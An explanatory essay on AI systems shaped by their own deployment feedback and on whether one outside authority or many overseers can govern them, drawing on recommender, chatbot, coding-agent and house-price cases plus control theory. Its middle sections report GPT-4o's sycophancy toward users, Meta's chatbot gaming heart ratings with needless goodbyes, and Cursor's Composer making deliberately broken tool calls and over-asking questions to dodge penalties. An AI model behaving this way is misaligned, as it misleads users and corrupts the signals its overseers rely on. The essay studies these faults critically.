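# External Control and Polycentric Governance of AI Systems Shaped by Their Own Feedback

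## What does it mean for an AI system to be shaped by its own feedback?

Many AI systems keep changing after their developers release them, partly because of how people use them. People react to what a system shows them, the developer trains the next version on those reactions, and people whom the earlier version has already influenced then use the new one. This is called deployment feedback, which covers any path by which using an AI system changes that system, its later training data or the people it acts on. Writers in several fields study how such systems behave and disagree about how to govern them. Some want one outside body with the power to correct or stop the system. Others expect better results from many overseers who are partly independent of one another.

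### One song, once round the loop

Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service, offers a personal stream called My Vibe on smart speakers. The software picks every track without the listener naming an artist, genre or mood. *Sona Technical Report* (2026), by the team that built a new recommender for this stream, gives timings for the whole cycle from a listener's action to a changed model.

If the speaker plays a song that the listener would never have searched for and she lets it run to the end, Yandex's servers log the play. They group it with the events around it over a window of at least 15 minutes, then match it to the listening history the model used to choose the song, which produces one training example. A training process reads such examples from a queue and adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Updated weights go to the live service every 10 minutes.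 The median delay between her listening and the release of a model trained on it is 45 minutes, and the 99th percentile is an hour. The updated model then chooses music for her and for other people.

When a music service recommends a song and a listener plays it, the service learns from a play that would not have happened without the recommendation. A completed play also looks the same in the log whether she loved the song or was busy washing up, and the engineers describe most listening as passive. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey, divides the cycle into three stages: users produce data, the data train a model, and the model serves recommendations that affect what users do next. People also make choices that recommenders do not cause, and the simulation in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) lets users pick for themselves among items they already know. The larger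 the share of choices that come from the recommender, the more of its own training data it has caused. That share must be very high on a stream where the listener specifies nothing.

In a controlled test on live traffic, the new recommender increased active users by 4.53% and listening time by 6.30% over the old one. It is harder to tell whether users' taste widens or narrows over many rounds of retraining. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) found that results on this question often contradict one another because researchers use different datasets and methods. It recommends measuring the effects again each time the recommender is retrained.

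A system can respond to its surroundings without changing. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a paper on systems that learn by trial and reward, distinguishes three kinds of feedback. In control feedback, the system observes something and acts on it, as when a chatbot answers the latest message. In behaviour feedback, data from use change the rule by which the system acts. In exogenous feedback, the surroundings change in response to the system. Only behaviour and exogenous feedback count as deployment feedback, because control feedback alone changes neither the rule nor the surroundings.

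### Four loops

The fastest loop changes the model's weights. Users react, the developer trains the model on their reactions, and then releases an update, which is a new version of the model that goes into use, whether after hours or months. Yandex is not the only company that measures this delay in minutes. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, described a system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that can train on user actions by two routes. The batch route stores the actions until there are enough to train on. The online route trains on them as they arrive and sends changed weights to the live service at intervals of minutes. The engineers wanted the online route because a user's interests can shift from one minute to the next. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) presents a research system that cuts the delay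 from over 20 minutes to less than a second. Engineers chose to publish these figures, but Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, complained that researchers generally have no information about how often platforms retrain, which makes outside oversight harder.

A second loop goes through the people and markets that a system acts on. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of algorithms whose house price predictions influence what people pay, which then feeds into the next predictions. Prediction that changes the outcomes or data it is meant to predict is called performative prediction. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), in *Pretrained AI Models*, had already warned that populations might become more like what biased models predict of them.

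Feedback can change who uses a system. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, simulated a platform with 1,000 users, about half from a group with a strong average interest in a certain item and half from a group with a weaker one. Users left if the system did not recommend the item to them, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was then larger. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89, although no individual user's interests had changed.

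The speed of this loop depends on how long people take to act. Someone may press "skip" within seconds. Liu and colleagues mention shoppers who take a few days to buy something they saw recommended. A house sale takes weeks or months, so a loop that runs through house prices takes at least that long.

Models' outputs also change the training data. People publish text written by language models, developers collect web text to train later models, and errors in one generation can pass to the next. Kolt and colleagues add that workers paid to label data sometimes hand the job to an AI model. This loop can span companies, since a developer's web data may contain a competitor's outputs.

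A less obvious example is the Yandex recommender, which learned which tracks resemble each other partly from 220 to 240 million pairs of tracks that the recommender already in service had placed in the same response over three weeks. The way the new system represents similarity is therefore partly based on earlier automated choices. Elsewhere, its engineers cut the loop by discarding traffic from trial models so that it cannot leak back into training. For large language models, the data loop closes only when someone gathers the new text and trains another model on it. This suggests a delay of months or years, which is inferred from how developers work rather than measured.

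Finally, rules change how firms and people behave, which in turn changes what the rules need to cover. When people adapt strategically, Pagan and colleagues call this an adversarial feedback loop. If a college publishes its admission criteria, applicants will prepare for them, and some will become better students while others will only get better at the test. Pagan and colleagues also describe a model with too few inspectors to cover every site, in which incidents rise at uninspected sites and fall elsewhere in proportion to the amount of inspection. An inspector in this model who sees incident rates fall may be seeing little more than the effect of her own visits.

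Lawmakers act much more slowly than these systems update. The dates that Kolt and colleagues collect give a rough idea of their pace. China issued interim measures on generative AI in August 2023, and a draft law likely to supersede them began to circulate in March 2024. The United States issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, which President Trump revoked fifteen months later, in January 2025. The revocation came with a change of president, so evidence about the order's effects probably had little to do with it. A recommender that updates every ten minutes would go through about 65,000 updates in those fifteen months. Liu and colleagues report that only a small part of a recommendation model changes in any short window, so most of these updates would be tiny and the count overstates how much the model changes, but the difference in pace is still enormous.

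One decision can start several feedback loops. Pagan and colleagues sort feedback more finely, into five kinds, by the part of the decision process it changes, and their clearest example is lending. A lender that turns an applicant down never finds out whether she would have repaid, so its repayment data cover only the people it approved. If it lends to her at a higher rate because it rates her as risky, the higher rate makes her more likely to default. Other applicants, once they know how the scoring works, open extra credit lines to improve their scores.

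### Terms from control and from governance

Negative feedback shrinks a deviation, and positive feedback enlarges it. Neither word means good or bad, although some of the machine-learning literature uses them that way. A thermostat uses negative feedback when it turns on the heating in a cooling room to bring the temperature back to its setting. Deployment feedback can also reduce errors. In another simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommender initially underestimated one group's interest in an item, and the error fell to roughly zero as the record of real clicks grew. Predictive policing is the usual example of positive feedback. In a simulation that Pedreschi and colleagues recount, officers go where the software predicts the most crime and record more crime there because they are present, and the software then uses the new records to send them back.

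Whether a feedback loop is positive or negative does not determine whether the system settles, or whether it settles in a state that anyone wants. Pagan and colleagues point out that positive feedback guarantees instability only in linear systems, where the response stays proportional to the input. Many real systems have a limit (a district cannot receive more than all of the officers). Negative feedback is often equated with stability, but it can overshoot when it arrives late, as when someone adjusts a shower at the end of a long pipe.

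In control theory, a controller is anything that observes a system and acts on it to bring it towards a goal. It need not be a person or be outside the system. A thermostat is a controller. Yandex engineers were also controllers when they tested how much weight an early version of their ranking should give to likes. They had a goal, could measure the number of likes, and could change that number by adjusting the weight. With no weight, the number of likes showed no significant change from the existing service. With some weight it rose by 6.56%, and with double that weight it rose by 11.93%.

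An outside authority is a body separate from the developer and its users that has the power to change or stop the system. A familiar example is a medicines agency that can order a drug off the market. A company's own safety team does not qualify, nor does a university group that can publish a damning audit but cannot compel anyone to act on it.

A complex adaptive system consists of many interacting parts that adjust to one another, so that the behaviour of the whole is hard to infer from the parts. Kolt and colleagues start from the economist Herbert Simon's classic 1962 definition of "complex". In city traffic, for example, a navigation app gives each driver a sensible route, but Pedreschi and colleagues cite a traffic simulation in which travel times and emissions could rise once enough drivers used such apps, an effect that no single driver's route would have revealed.

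Polycentric governance is governance by many decision-making centres that are formally independent, overlap, and follow some shared rules. The term dates from a 1961 article on American cities by Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, which Elinor Ostrom quoted in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). For example, a metropolitan area with dozens of separate police departments is polycentric.

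### The dispute

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, studies what a controller must observe, how fast it must act and what means it needs to hold a system near a goal. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) applies some of this outlook to policy. It calls for developers to document what a learning system optimises and which feedback it uses, as part of external oversight and continuous monitoring in safety-critical fields.

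Researchers who study complex adaptive systems in physics, biology and the social sciences expect surprises because small changes can cascade. By the time harm is proven, it may already be difficult to act. Kolt and colleagues conclude that regulators should act early, on incomplete information, and keep revising their rules.

Scholars of polycentric governance began by studying cities whose overlapping agencies looked chaotic to reformers, and found that many of them worked well. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) claims that the same arrangement has advantages for AI because overlapping jurisdictions can try different rules and find workable ones sooner, and because dispersed vetoes make it harder for any one interest to capture the whole system.

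The dispute is whether one outside authority can steer a system that its own use keeps changing, or whether many partly independent overseers do better. Supporters of a single authority argue that somebody has to be able to see the whole system and stop it, and that several bodies with partial powers may each wait for the others to act. Critics argue that a single authority may lack local knowledge, respond too slowly and make oversight fragile. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on James Scott, a political scientist who described how central schemes fail when they suppress local practical knowledge, and *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) objects to concentrating oversight in a "single fragile layer". Much of this is still argument by analogy. Scott was writing about states, and *From Firms to Computation* leaves the measurements needed to compare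 these arrangements to future work.

The two positions can also be combined, because "outside" describes where an overseer stands and "many centres" describes how many overseers there are. A central regulator can therefore be one centre among several. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* describes such an arrangement, in which developers test, deploying organisations monitor locally, regulators set and enforce standards, and the public applies pressure. The 1961 article already allowed for independent jurisdictions that have "recourse to central mechanisms to resolve conflicts". *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) draws on American federalism and divides the work by subject. Countries would coordinate on existential risks, basic rights and technical compatibility, and could differ on the rest.

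A system is not polycentric if one centre holds all the authority and lends some of it to others. A national regulator that opens regional offices, and can close them the next year, has decentralised its work but is still the only centre of decision.

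## What has been seen when AI systems learn from their own use?

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week. By Sunday the company could see that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Engineers changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

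In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). When OpenAI trains an update, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked useful by itself. The company called this an early assessment, and the post describes no experiment that removes only the ratings, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much they contributed.

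OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of the fixed question sets it ran before release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. The company also gave the update to a small number of real users, who seemed to like it, but it judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same kind of rating had helped train the update, so an update that had become better at winning approval was likely to do well in the trial.

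Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the user data looked good. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, reported a clearer warning. In The Decoder's summary of that reporting, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found this version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it.

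The April update was probably only part of the problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a republished Times article, dates one of the first signs of trouble to March, when company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. Those people were using a version from before the update.

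### Do ratings create sycophancy or amplify it?

Meta ran the kind of experiment that is missing from OpenAI's account. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's researchers used the heart emoji that people attach to about one in a thousand responses from the Meta AI chatbot. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a response would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

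Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one. Hearts are rare, so the larger gain amounts to about 28 more per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the smaller weight and to 2.8% with the larger one. In one conversation, the version with the larger weight kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

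This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Meta's researchers noticed it by reading responses and comparing the three versions. They limited it by choosing a smaller weight, and they suggest rewarding hearts only when the response is also helpful, which they left to later work. The experiment covers one pass through the feedback loop. If the team had then trained on hearts collected by the goodbye version, the new data would presumably have contained even more goodbyes with hearts.

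Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on people's preferences pushes a model towards agreement. Take all the responses that the model might give before this training, and suppose that a fraction *p* of them endorse the user's belief. The direction of the first change depends on the covariance between endorsing the belief and receiving a high reward. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, this is

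covariance = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (average reward when the model agrees − average reward when it does not).

If a model endorses a mistaken belief in 20% of its responses, and those responses score 0.1 higher on average than the rest, the covariance between agreement and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. This is small but positive, so training will increase agreement. If the agreeing responses scored lower, training would reduce it. In computational experiments, such score gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every set-up. The proposed remedy is to subtract just enough reward from agreeing responses to keep agreement from rising above its starting level.

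The formula also implies that a model must already show some agreement with users for it to be amplified, and models usually do. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) covers 13 openly available models and training stages from five families. Every base model, meaning a model that has only learned to predict text, already deferred to claims that a user put in the prompt. Dropping a correct answer because the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every model that had gone through later training. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from 30 families and found sycophancy before post-training in most of them. Later stages sometimes strengthened it and sometimes weakened it. Huang and Cai measured following an opinion and yielding to pressure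 on moral questions, so the two studies do not test quite the same thing. Together, they make it unlikely that thumbs-up ratings created the behaviour.

Huang and Cai also found that two models can be equally sycophantic on average but yield on different questions. A checkpoint from Tülu-3 8B's own preference training removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting which questions that model would yield on, while a sibling model trained differently from the same base removed only 19%. An outside inspector who knows a closely related model may therefore know little about where the released model is weak.

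### A new version every five hours

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so ratings from one version could take months to shape the next. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, retrains its coding model, Composer, much more often, using the behaviour of the programmers who use it. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wrote in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (reinforcement learning) that a new version can go out "as often as every five hours".

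Each cycle collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor's software turns users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts all of the model's weights. The engineers then run coding tests to look for serious regressions and release the new version if the results are good. They want the cycle to be short so the data come from the model they are training, or from a version very close to it. Data from an older version would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

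In a controlled test on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The company gives no margin of error for either figure. Kept code is stronger evidence of usefulness than a heart emoji, since a programmer who keeps code has usually found some use for it.

Composer still learned to exploit its reward. The training pipeline originally threw out any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly, for instance when trying to read a file. A broken call therefore avoided the bad score for failing a task, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

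In the second, subtler case, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Cursor's staff had not seen the change in their monitoring data and altered the reward.

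Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training than in simulation but also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will complain. They have a point, since a model that cheats in a simulator simply gets a higher score. But complaints help only if they reach the training data, and in the case of the broken tool calls the pipeline was discarding the examples that showed the failure. The post also doesn't include how long either fault lasted or how many versions carried it. OpenAI took about five days from starting its release to finishing its rollback. At Cursor's fastest pace, a fault that lasted five days would pass through 24 versions.

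### Learning from what people type

Cursor can check whether users keep an edit, but the developer of a general chatbot often has only the user's next message to go on. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines such messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 26.5% of user messages, users tried the same request again with some feedback, such as a correction or an added detail. Only 1.25% of messages expressed praise.

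Jin and colleagues turned these corrections into training data. A Llama model used the user's complaint to rewrite its unsatisfactory answer, and was then trained to prefer the rewrite to the original. This raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, although in that part of the study simulated users pointed out errors in mathematical solutions. The team also found that filtering out poor-quality data was essential. The study used a fixed set of conversations, so the improved model never learned from people's reactions to its improved answers.

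Much of what people type is also ambiguous. *WildReward* (2026) includes instructions for grading a user's follow-up message on a scale where the top score, 5, means explicit satisfaction. "Okay, next question" counts as neutral, but the grader may then look at the chatbot's answer and change the grade to 4 if the answer was very good, or to 1 if it was poor. A grade changed this way reflects the grader's opinion of the answer rather than the user's.

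In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested this kind of learning over long periods. Small language models did 30 tasks a day, and each night they trained on the attempts that seemed successful to a judge. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives" with simulated users, some as long as a year. The judges included a check against the true outcome, the model's own opinion of its work, and a separate small model that read the user's reaction.

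Models that judged themselves improved and then got worse. One version of the judge that read users' reactions counted polite resignation, such as "Thank you so much for trying!", as success, and three of its five runs collapsed after a single night of training on these misjudged reactions. Kongsilp then built a version that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs stayed close to the ideal for two weeks. They then declined because clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 they did no better than the models that judged themselves. Measurements that stopped after two weeks would have missed this decline.

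A further test used customer-service tasks in which the customer could not see whether the system had carried out the request. The judge read people's reactions correctly, but 80% of the lessons it passed on were still failures for which customers had thanked the agent. Reading users better cannot fix this, because the users lacked the information. The test used very small models and simulated people, so the speed of decay may be a poor guide to ChatGPT, but the problem of customers being satisfied by mistake seems likely to carry over.

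### House prices and a loop that corrects itself

Zillow, an American property website, shows an automatic price estimate called the Zestimate for about 104 million homes. Sellers look at the estimate when they set an asking price, and Zillow uses asking and sale prices to update its estimates for similar homes. One might expect an error in one estimate to affect these prices, carry over into later estimates, and grow.

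Fu, Jin and Liu measured each step in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?* (2023, revised from a 2022 paper). They recorded the web pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. A nice house can have both a high estimate and a high price even if the estimate doesn't affect the price, so they used three dates in 2019 when Zillow changed its algorithm. Estimates jumped on those dates, but buyers and sellers had no reason to change their tastes at the same time.

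When the estimate before listing was 1% higher, sellers asked 0.733% more. Once a home was on the market, a 1% higher estimate raised the final price by 0.081%, for a given asking price. Because both effects are smaller than the 1% change that caused them, errors in the estimates shrink over time. If the estimates for a neighbourhood are 20% too high, asking prices rise by about 14.7%. If Zillow based its next estimates on those asking prices alone, the increase would shrink to 10.7% in the following round, 7.9% in the one after that, and eventually almost nothing. In Fu and colleagues' simulation of 10,000 homes, where sale prices also fed into the estimates, a 20% shock disappeared after about 60 weekly periods. Averaging over many comparable homes also reduces errors, since those in opposite directions cancel.

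They then looked for the same pattern in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, which pushed prices up in some postcodes and down in others. The gaps closed within a few months. *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* (2024) raises the objection that this shock came from outside the feedback loop between people and the algorithm. The objection is fair, because prices could have recovered as the emergency eased. The measured effects and the simulation, which do not depend on the pandemic, are stronger evidence.

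*Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023) describes a more worrying possibility. Zillow publishes a range around each estimate to show its confidence in the estimate. If sellers follow the estimate, sale prices land close to it, and the algorithm looks more accurate than it is. The range then narrows, sellers trust the estimate more, and prices land closer still. In the paper's mathematical model, this can continue until everyone follows the estimate completely and prices have no connection with what buyers would otherwise have paid.

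The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Malik and Manzoor agree that a mistake about a single home fades, and they do not predict a price bubble. Fu and colleagues hold people's reliance on the estimate fixed in their simulation, whereas Malik and Manzoor let it grow. If reliance rose until a 1% change in the estimate produced a 1% change in price, errors would stop shrinking. The mathematics of performative prediction deals with the general conditions under which such loops settle. In Malik and Manzoor's own data, average reliance is about 15%, far from their worst case. At that level, an extra $10,000 on the estimate adds $1,500 to the sale price.

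Malik and Manzoor do have one suggestive observation. When Zillow overhauled its algorithm in June 2021, the average error fell from 4.36% to 3.41%, but the published range widened from 22.69% to 24.66%. A more accurate algorithm would normally produce a narrower range. Malik and Manzoor think the old ranges may have been too narrow, but they note that this does not confirm their model.

### Models that learn from models

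In the slower data loop, models learn from text and images that AI systems generated. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output. Rare material disappeared first, and later generations drifted away from the original data until their output was of little use. They called this model collapse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the damage depends on discarding the old data. When they kept the original real data and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse.

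Both results are now two years old, and both concern what happens when nobody selects the generated data. In Kongsilp's experiments, every model learned from its own output. Under the ideal judge, training used only the attempts that the benchmark had confirmed as successes, and those models served as the standard for the others. Across 97 of the two-week lives, a higher share of failed attempts among the lessons tended to go with a lower final result (the rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). So the origin of the data may matter less than whether something reliable checks it. Most text on the web, unlike a purchase in a simulated shop, has no right answer to check against.

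Developers also deliberately use AI systems to build their successors. OpenAI says that some of the example answers it trains on come from existing models, and Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort their conversations. The practice has since spread to AI research itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026 it added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic produced both figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings for the second.

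The share of code written by AI measures how much of the work AI does, but not how much sooner the next model arrives or how much better that model is at building its successor. As with the Zestimate, the test is whether each pass through the loop returns more than went in. Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September 2026, judge that these loops are not yet self-sustaining. That judgment is compatible with a high share of AI-written code, because a company can hand most of its programming to a model and still depend on people and new computers for its progress.

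### Who noticed?

No outside authority found or fixed any of these faults. OpenAI withdrew its own update, Cursor's engineers repaired their own reward, and Meta's researchers compared their own versions. Outsiders were still of some use, since OpenAI's rollback came after public complaints. Zillow's was the only one of these feedback loops that independent researchers measured in the field. They could do so because Zillow publishes its estimates on public web pages, whereas nobody can collect Cursor's reward signals or ChatGPT's ratings that way.

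This skews the record, because the companies chose which incidents to describe and have an incentive to write about faults they found quickly and repaired. Cursor's post also promotes its product. The accounts are still valuable because they include admissions that reflect badly on the companies, such as OpenAI's statement that it released the update despite its testers' doubts. They show that learning from users can go wrong in ordinary commercial products and that developers sometimes catch the faults, but not what fraction they catch.

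The faults in these accounts were also easy to see once somebody looked, such as a chatbot saying goodbye in the middle of a conversation or a coding assistant no longer editing code. Han and colleagues mention a weakness that would be much harder to spot, which is that their reward model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones. If a chatbot drifted towards pleasant falsehoods, users would keep giving it hearts and would have no reason to complain. Without the benchmark's record of what had really happened, Kongsilp could not have counted the failures that customers had been thankful for.

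## What must an outside controller know and do to steer a changing system?

OpenAI, Cursor and Meta could fix faults in their own systems because their engineers could see the reward signals and change them. An outside authority usually can't do either. Control theory has exact terms for these two abilities, which a small invented example can introduce.

### A chatbot that agrees too often

Suppose an authority wants a chatbot to endorse users' mistaken beliefs in no more than 5% of its replies, but the chatbot does so in 15%. The excess, *e*, is 10 percentage points. Users have also grown used to agreement and reward it with their ratings, so each update adds more of it. At the moment this habit, *h*, adds 2 points per update, and the excess in turn strengthens the habit. If the authority does nothing,

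next *e* = *e* + *h*

next *h* = *h* + 0.04 × *e*

One update later, the excess is 12 points and the habit adds 2.4. After another, the figures are 14.4 and 2.88. Each update multiplies both by 1.2.

The state of a system is the smallest set of numbers that, together with the controller's future actions, determines what happens next. Here it consists of the excess *e* and the habit *h*. The excess alone isn't enough, because two chatbots that both agree 10 points too often will later agree at different rates if the users of one have a stronger habit.

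A system is observable if a controller can work out its state from a record of measurements and the controller's own actions. The authority in this example can find the habit without surveying users, by measuring the excess before and after an update and taking the difference, 12 − 10 = 2. But if each measurement may be off by a point, the difference may be off by two, as much as the habit itself. Other things stay hidden however long the record is. For example, an authority that received only Meta's count of hearts could watch for years without learning that a chatbot had drifted towards pleasant falsehoods.

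A system is controllable if a controller's actions can bring it from any state to any other in a limited number of steps. Suppose the authority can order the company to cut the excess but can't directly control users. If it removes all 10 points at once, the habit raises endorsements by 2 points at the next update and by a total of 4 after the second. To weaken the habit, the authority must keep endorsements below the target for a while. The system still counts as controllable because a deep enough cut would eliminate the habit in a single update, but that cut would have to take endorsements 50 points below a target of 5%, which is impossible. The formal definition puts no limit on the size of an action, but real actions are limited. Even if the company held endorsements at zero, the habit would shrink by only 0.2 points per update and take ten updates to disappear. A rollback like OpenAI's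 has the same weakness, because it restores the old model but doesn't change users' habits.

A system is stable if it stays near its resting point after a small disturbance, and asymptotically stable if it also returns there. Without a controller, this chatbot is unstable because any excess grows. A controller can stabilize it only if the controller can both observe the excess and act on it.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

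It seems natural that a controller also needs a model of what it controls, and many writers cite a theorem as proof. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, imagined a system in which some event happens, a regulator responds, and the two together determine an outcome. One of their examples is an airport and its control tower. They counted regulation as successful if the outcomes had the lowest possible entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when the outcome is always the same. (This rewards constancy rather than safety, since an airport where every plane crashed would also score zero.)

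To prove the theorem, suppose that one of the best regulators responds to the same event in ways that sometimes produce outcome A and sometimes outcome B. Shifting some of its responses towards whichever outcome is more common overall would reduce the spread of outcomes, so it can't be one of the best. All the responses that a best regulator uses for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can keep one of them and drop the rest without doing any worse. This leaves a rule that gives one response to each event, which is all that "model" means in the theorem.

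The title therefore overstates what the proof shows. Conant and Ashby themselves noted that some equally successful regulators are not models, although they called these unnecessarily complex. The theorem also doesn't cover regulators that perform adequately but not optimally. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth calls the title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He points out that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, and that a regulator that merely copied this state as its output would count as a model. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that such a loose definition covers systems that use no internal model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. The stronger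 reading still appears in *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which argues against using the theorem to prove that machines are conscious but takes it to show that a good regulator "must contain a model".

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that if a regulator keeps itself and its surroundings within acceptable states indefinitely, an observer can always describe it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. But these beliefs may be trivial, and another observer might attribute different ones. The theorem therefore covers simple robots that do their job without any apparent model, but it also makes "has a model" a weak claim.

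Wentworth instead asks when a regulator has to store a model. He requires that information arrives in stages, that the regulator has a reason to store as little as possible, and that later information can determine which of many problems the regulator faces. Under these conditions, the best regulator has to keep exactly the probabilities it assigns to the system's possible states. They roughly describe an authority that examines a chatbot once, keeps a short file and must later answer questions nobody has yet asked. They may not apply to an authority that can test the live system again whenever a question comes up.

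In their 1970 paper, Conant and Ashby distinguished regulation that reacts to errors from regulation that reacts to their causes. A cow's brain raises heat production if its blood cools, but nerves in its skin normally detect cold air first, so the cow can respond before its blood cools. Regulation by error always leaves some variation, because the regulator can't act until an error occurs. An authority that collects incident reports regulates by error. One that reviewed a new reward signal before release, such as the thumbs-up signal in OpenAI's April update, would be closer to regulating by cause.

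They also remark that if the system's statistics drift slowly, the best regulator needs a model that changes with them. The theorem then holds only over periods when the statistics are nearly constant, which may be short for an AI model that its developer retrains every few hours.

### Acting on old figures

Delay gives a much firmer reason to want a model. A single deviation *x* is enough to show why. It grows by a factor *a* at each update, and the authority subtracts a correction proportional to the deviation it saw *d* updates ago:

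*x*(*t* + 1) = *a x*(*t*) − *k x*(*t* − *d*)

The number *k* is the strength of the correction. With *a* = 1.2 and no delay, *k* = 0.7 halves the deviation at each update, because 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5.

With a delay of two updates, the same correction makes the system swing further from its target each time. A deviation of 10 units grows to 12 and then 14.4 before the authority reacts to the original 10. The authority keeps subtracting after the excess is gone, which drives the system to about 19 units below the target. It then pushes back for too long in the other direction, and the system reaches about 28 units above the target.

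A weaker correction would still work, but the range of suitable strengths shrinks quickly as the delay grows.

| Delay, in updates | Corrections *k* that work when *a* = 1.2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | between 0.2 and 2.2 |
| 1 | between 0.2 and 1.0 |
| 2 | between 0.2 and 0.57 |
| 3 | between 0.2 and 0.37 |
| 4 | between 0.2 and 0.27 |
| 5 | none |

The lower end stays at 0.2 because a smaller correction can't offset growth of 20%. The upper end falls because strong corrections overshoot more as the delay grows. *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − ax(n) + bx(n−k) = 0* (Kuruklis, 1994) gives the exact conditions for equations of this kind. A deviation dies out only if every solution *z* of *z*^(*d*+1) − *a z*^*d* + *k* = 0 has magnitude less than 1. The two ends of the range meet when *a* = (*d* + 1)/*d*, so a correction can work only if *a* is below that limit. For a delay of five updates, the limit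 is exactly 1.2, which is why the last row is empty.

Suppose an authority works from figures that are three months old, and the developer releases an update every five hours, Cursor's fastest pace. Then *d* is about 438 and *a* must be below about 1.0023, so the deviation must grow by less than a quarter of one percent per update.

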